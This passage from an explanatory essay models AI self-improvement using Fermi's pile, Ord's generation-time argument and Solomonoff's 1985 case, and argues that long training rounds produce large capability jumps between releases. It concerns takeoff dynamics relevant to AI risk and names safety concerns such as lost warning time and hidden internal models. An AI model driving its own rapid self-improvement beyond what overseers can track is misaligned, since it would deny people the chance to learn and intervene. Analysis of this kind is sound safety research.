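In the growth equation, every improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In a real laboratory this takes time, and such a delay can slow growth greatly, as it did in Fermi's pile. With *k* at 1.0006, the number of neutrons took about 1,155 generations to double. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fragments left by earlier fissions. They lengthened the average generation to about a tenth of a second, so each doubling took two minutes. Yudkowsky explains that if the pile had reached the same *k* without these delayed neutrons, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth would have been 1,200 times as fast with the same return per generation.

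Ord argues that models of self-improvement have neglected the generation time, which in AI is the time needed to complete one round of self-improvement, for example by designing and training a new model that then takes over the research. Suppose each round adds *A*² to a system that starts with an *A* of 1. If improvement is instead continuous, with d*A*/d*t* = *A*², *A* reaches infinity after one unit of time, say a year. With one round a year, *A* goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This growth is extraordinarily fast, but *A* remains finite after any number of years because each round adds a finite amount.

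Ord proves that *A* becomes infinite by some date if and only if two conditions hold. The lengths of all the rounds must add up to a finite time, so that infinitely many rounds fit in before that date, and the gains from all the rounds must add up without limit. Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in 1985 that meets both. Suppose people double the speed of computers every two years, and AIs then take over the research. Their first doubling also takes two years. They then run on computers that are twice as fast, so they think twice as fast and the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ...), so computer speed in the model becomes infinite by the end of the fourth year.

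For growth to become infinite by some date, the rounds have to shorten quickly enough. If they took 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, about 12,000 of them would fit into the first ten years, but only a finite number would be finished by any given date, so growth would stay finite however large the gain per round. In Solomonoff's case, adding just 1 to *A* in every round would be enough for infinite growth.

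Real rounds of improvement cannot keep shrinking towards zero. Ord estimates that a round takes decades for a new way of making chips, months for a better training process, and seconds for a change to a scaffold. The shortest rounds affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects their gains to run out soon if the model itself stays the same. This fits the experiments in which agents rewrote their scaffolds and gained most of the benefit early.

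Training is probably the hardest part of the loop to shorten, since a large run can take three months or more. Forethought suggests that laboratories could use some of each efficiency gain to save time. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a laboratory could train a model with ten times the effective resources in a third of the time. It could also train an existing model further instead of starting again. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities but say nobody knows how much they can shorten training.

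If no doubling in Solomonoff's case could take less than a month, the first five would take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one would take a month. By the end of the fourth year, computers would be 64 times as fast instead of infinitely fast. They would then improve about 4,000-fold a year until they neared a physical limit. Ord thinks a similar course is quite plausible for AI as a whole. Progress would start at its human pace, accelerate as machines took over and shortened each round of improvement, continue at a much faster but steady exponential rate, and then level off.

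His result also makes an explosion harder to recognise. If an AI's ability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after, and the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, ability would not become infinite by any date, though many people would conclude from the first three months that it was heading for infinity. The outcome depends on growth at every later level, so measurements over a limited range can't settle it without assumptions about the rest of the curve. A value of *r* above 1 today would be some evidence that an explosion had begun, and Ord suggests also tracking how far and how fast the generation time could fall.

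But the argument for a sudden jump does not require infinite growth, and a different consequence of generation time is important to it.

### Larger steps between releases

When each round of improvement takes a long time, capability rises in steps. An AI that is training its successor changes little while it works, and the gains all arrive at once with the new model. If the AI doing the research is much better than the one before it but each round still takes as long, the steps get larger.

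Suppose software used to double in efficiency every six months, and each new model still takes six months to design and train. As AI takes over more of the research, successive rounds bring one, two, four and eight doublings, so the new models are 2, 4, 16 and 256 times as efficient as the ones they replace. The last round makes four years of progress at the original rate in half a year, which would be a discontinuity of three and a half years by AI Impacts' measure. A single round would have to bring 21 doublings, or about a two-millionfold gain, to reach the ten-year threshold.

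This is the only sense in which the growth model produces jumps. They come from the delay in installing improvements and do not depend on any threshold in the ability to create modules. If the laboratory could install its improvements every week, it could spread the same eight doublings over 26 updates of about 24 percent each. In practice it would progress even faster, because each update would help with the next. Shorter rounds therefore make growth faster but smoother, so each new model is less of a surprise.

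Ord considers the taller steps dangerous in themselves, because society would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems before it faced very powerful ones. But a laboratory has some control over the height of the steps. It can save and test copies of a model during training, or stop a round early and release a weaker model. One restriction Ord lists, a limit on how much capability could rise in a month, would have much the same effect.

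Progress that looks like a sudden jump to the public may look gradual to researchers inside a laboratory, as the comparison between Anthropic's released and unreleased models suggested. If laboratories use their best systems for research and release only some of them, the public will see larger jumps than the researchers do, even if the rounds of improvement become short.
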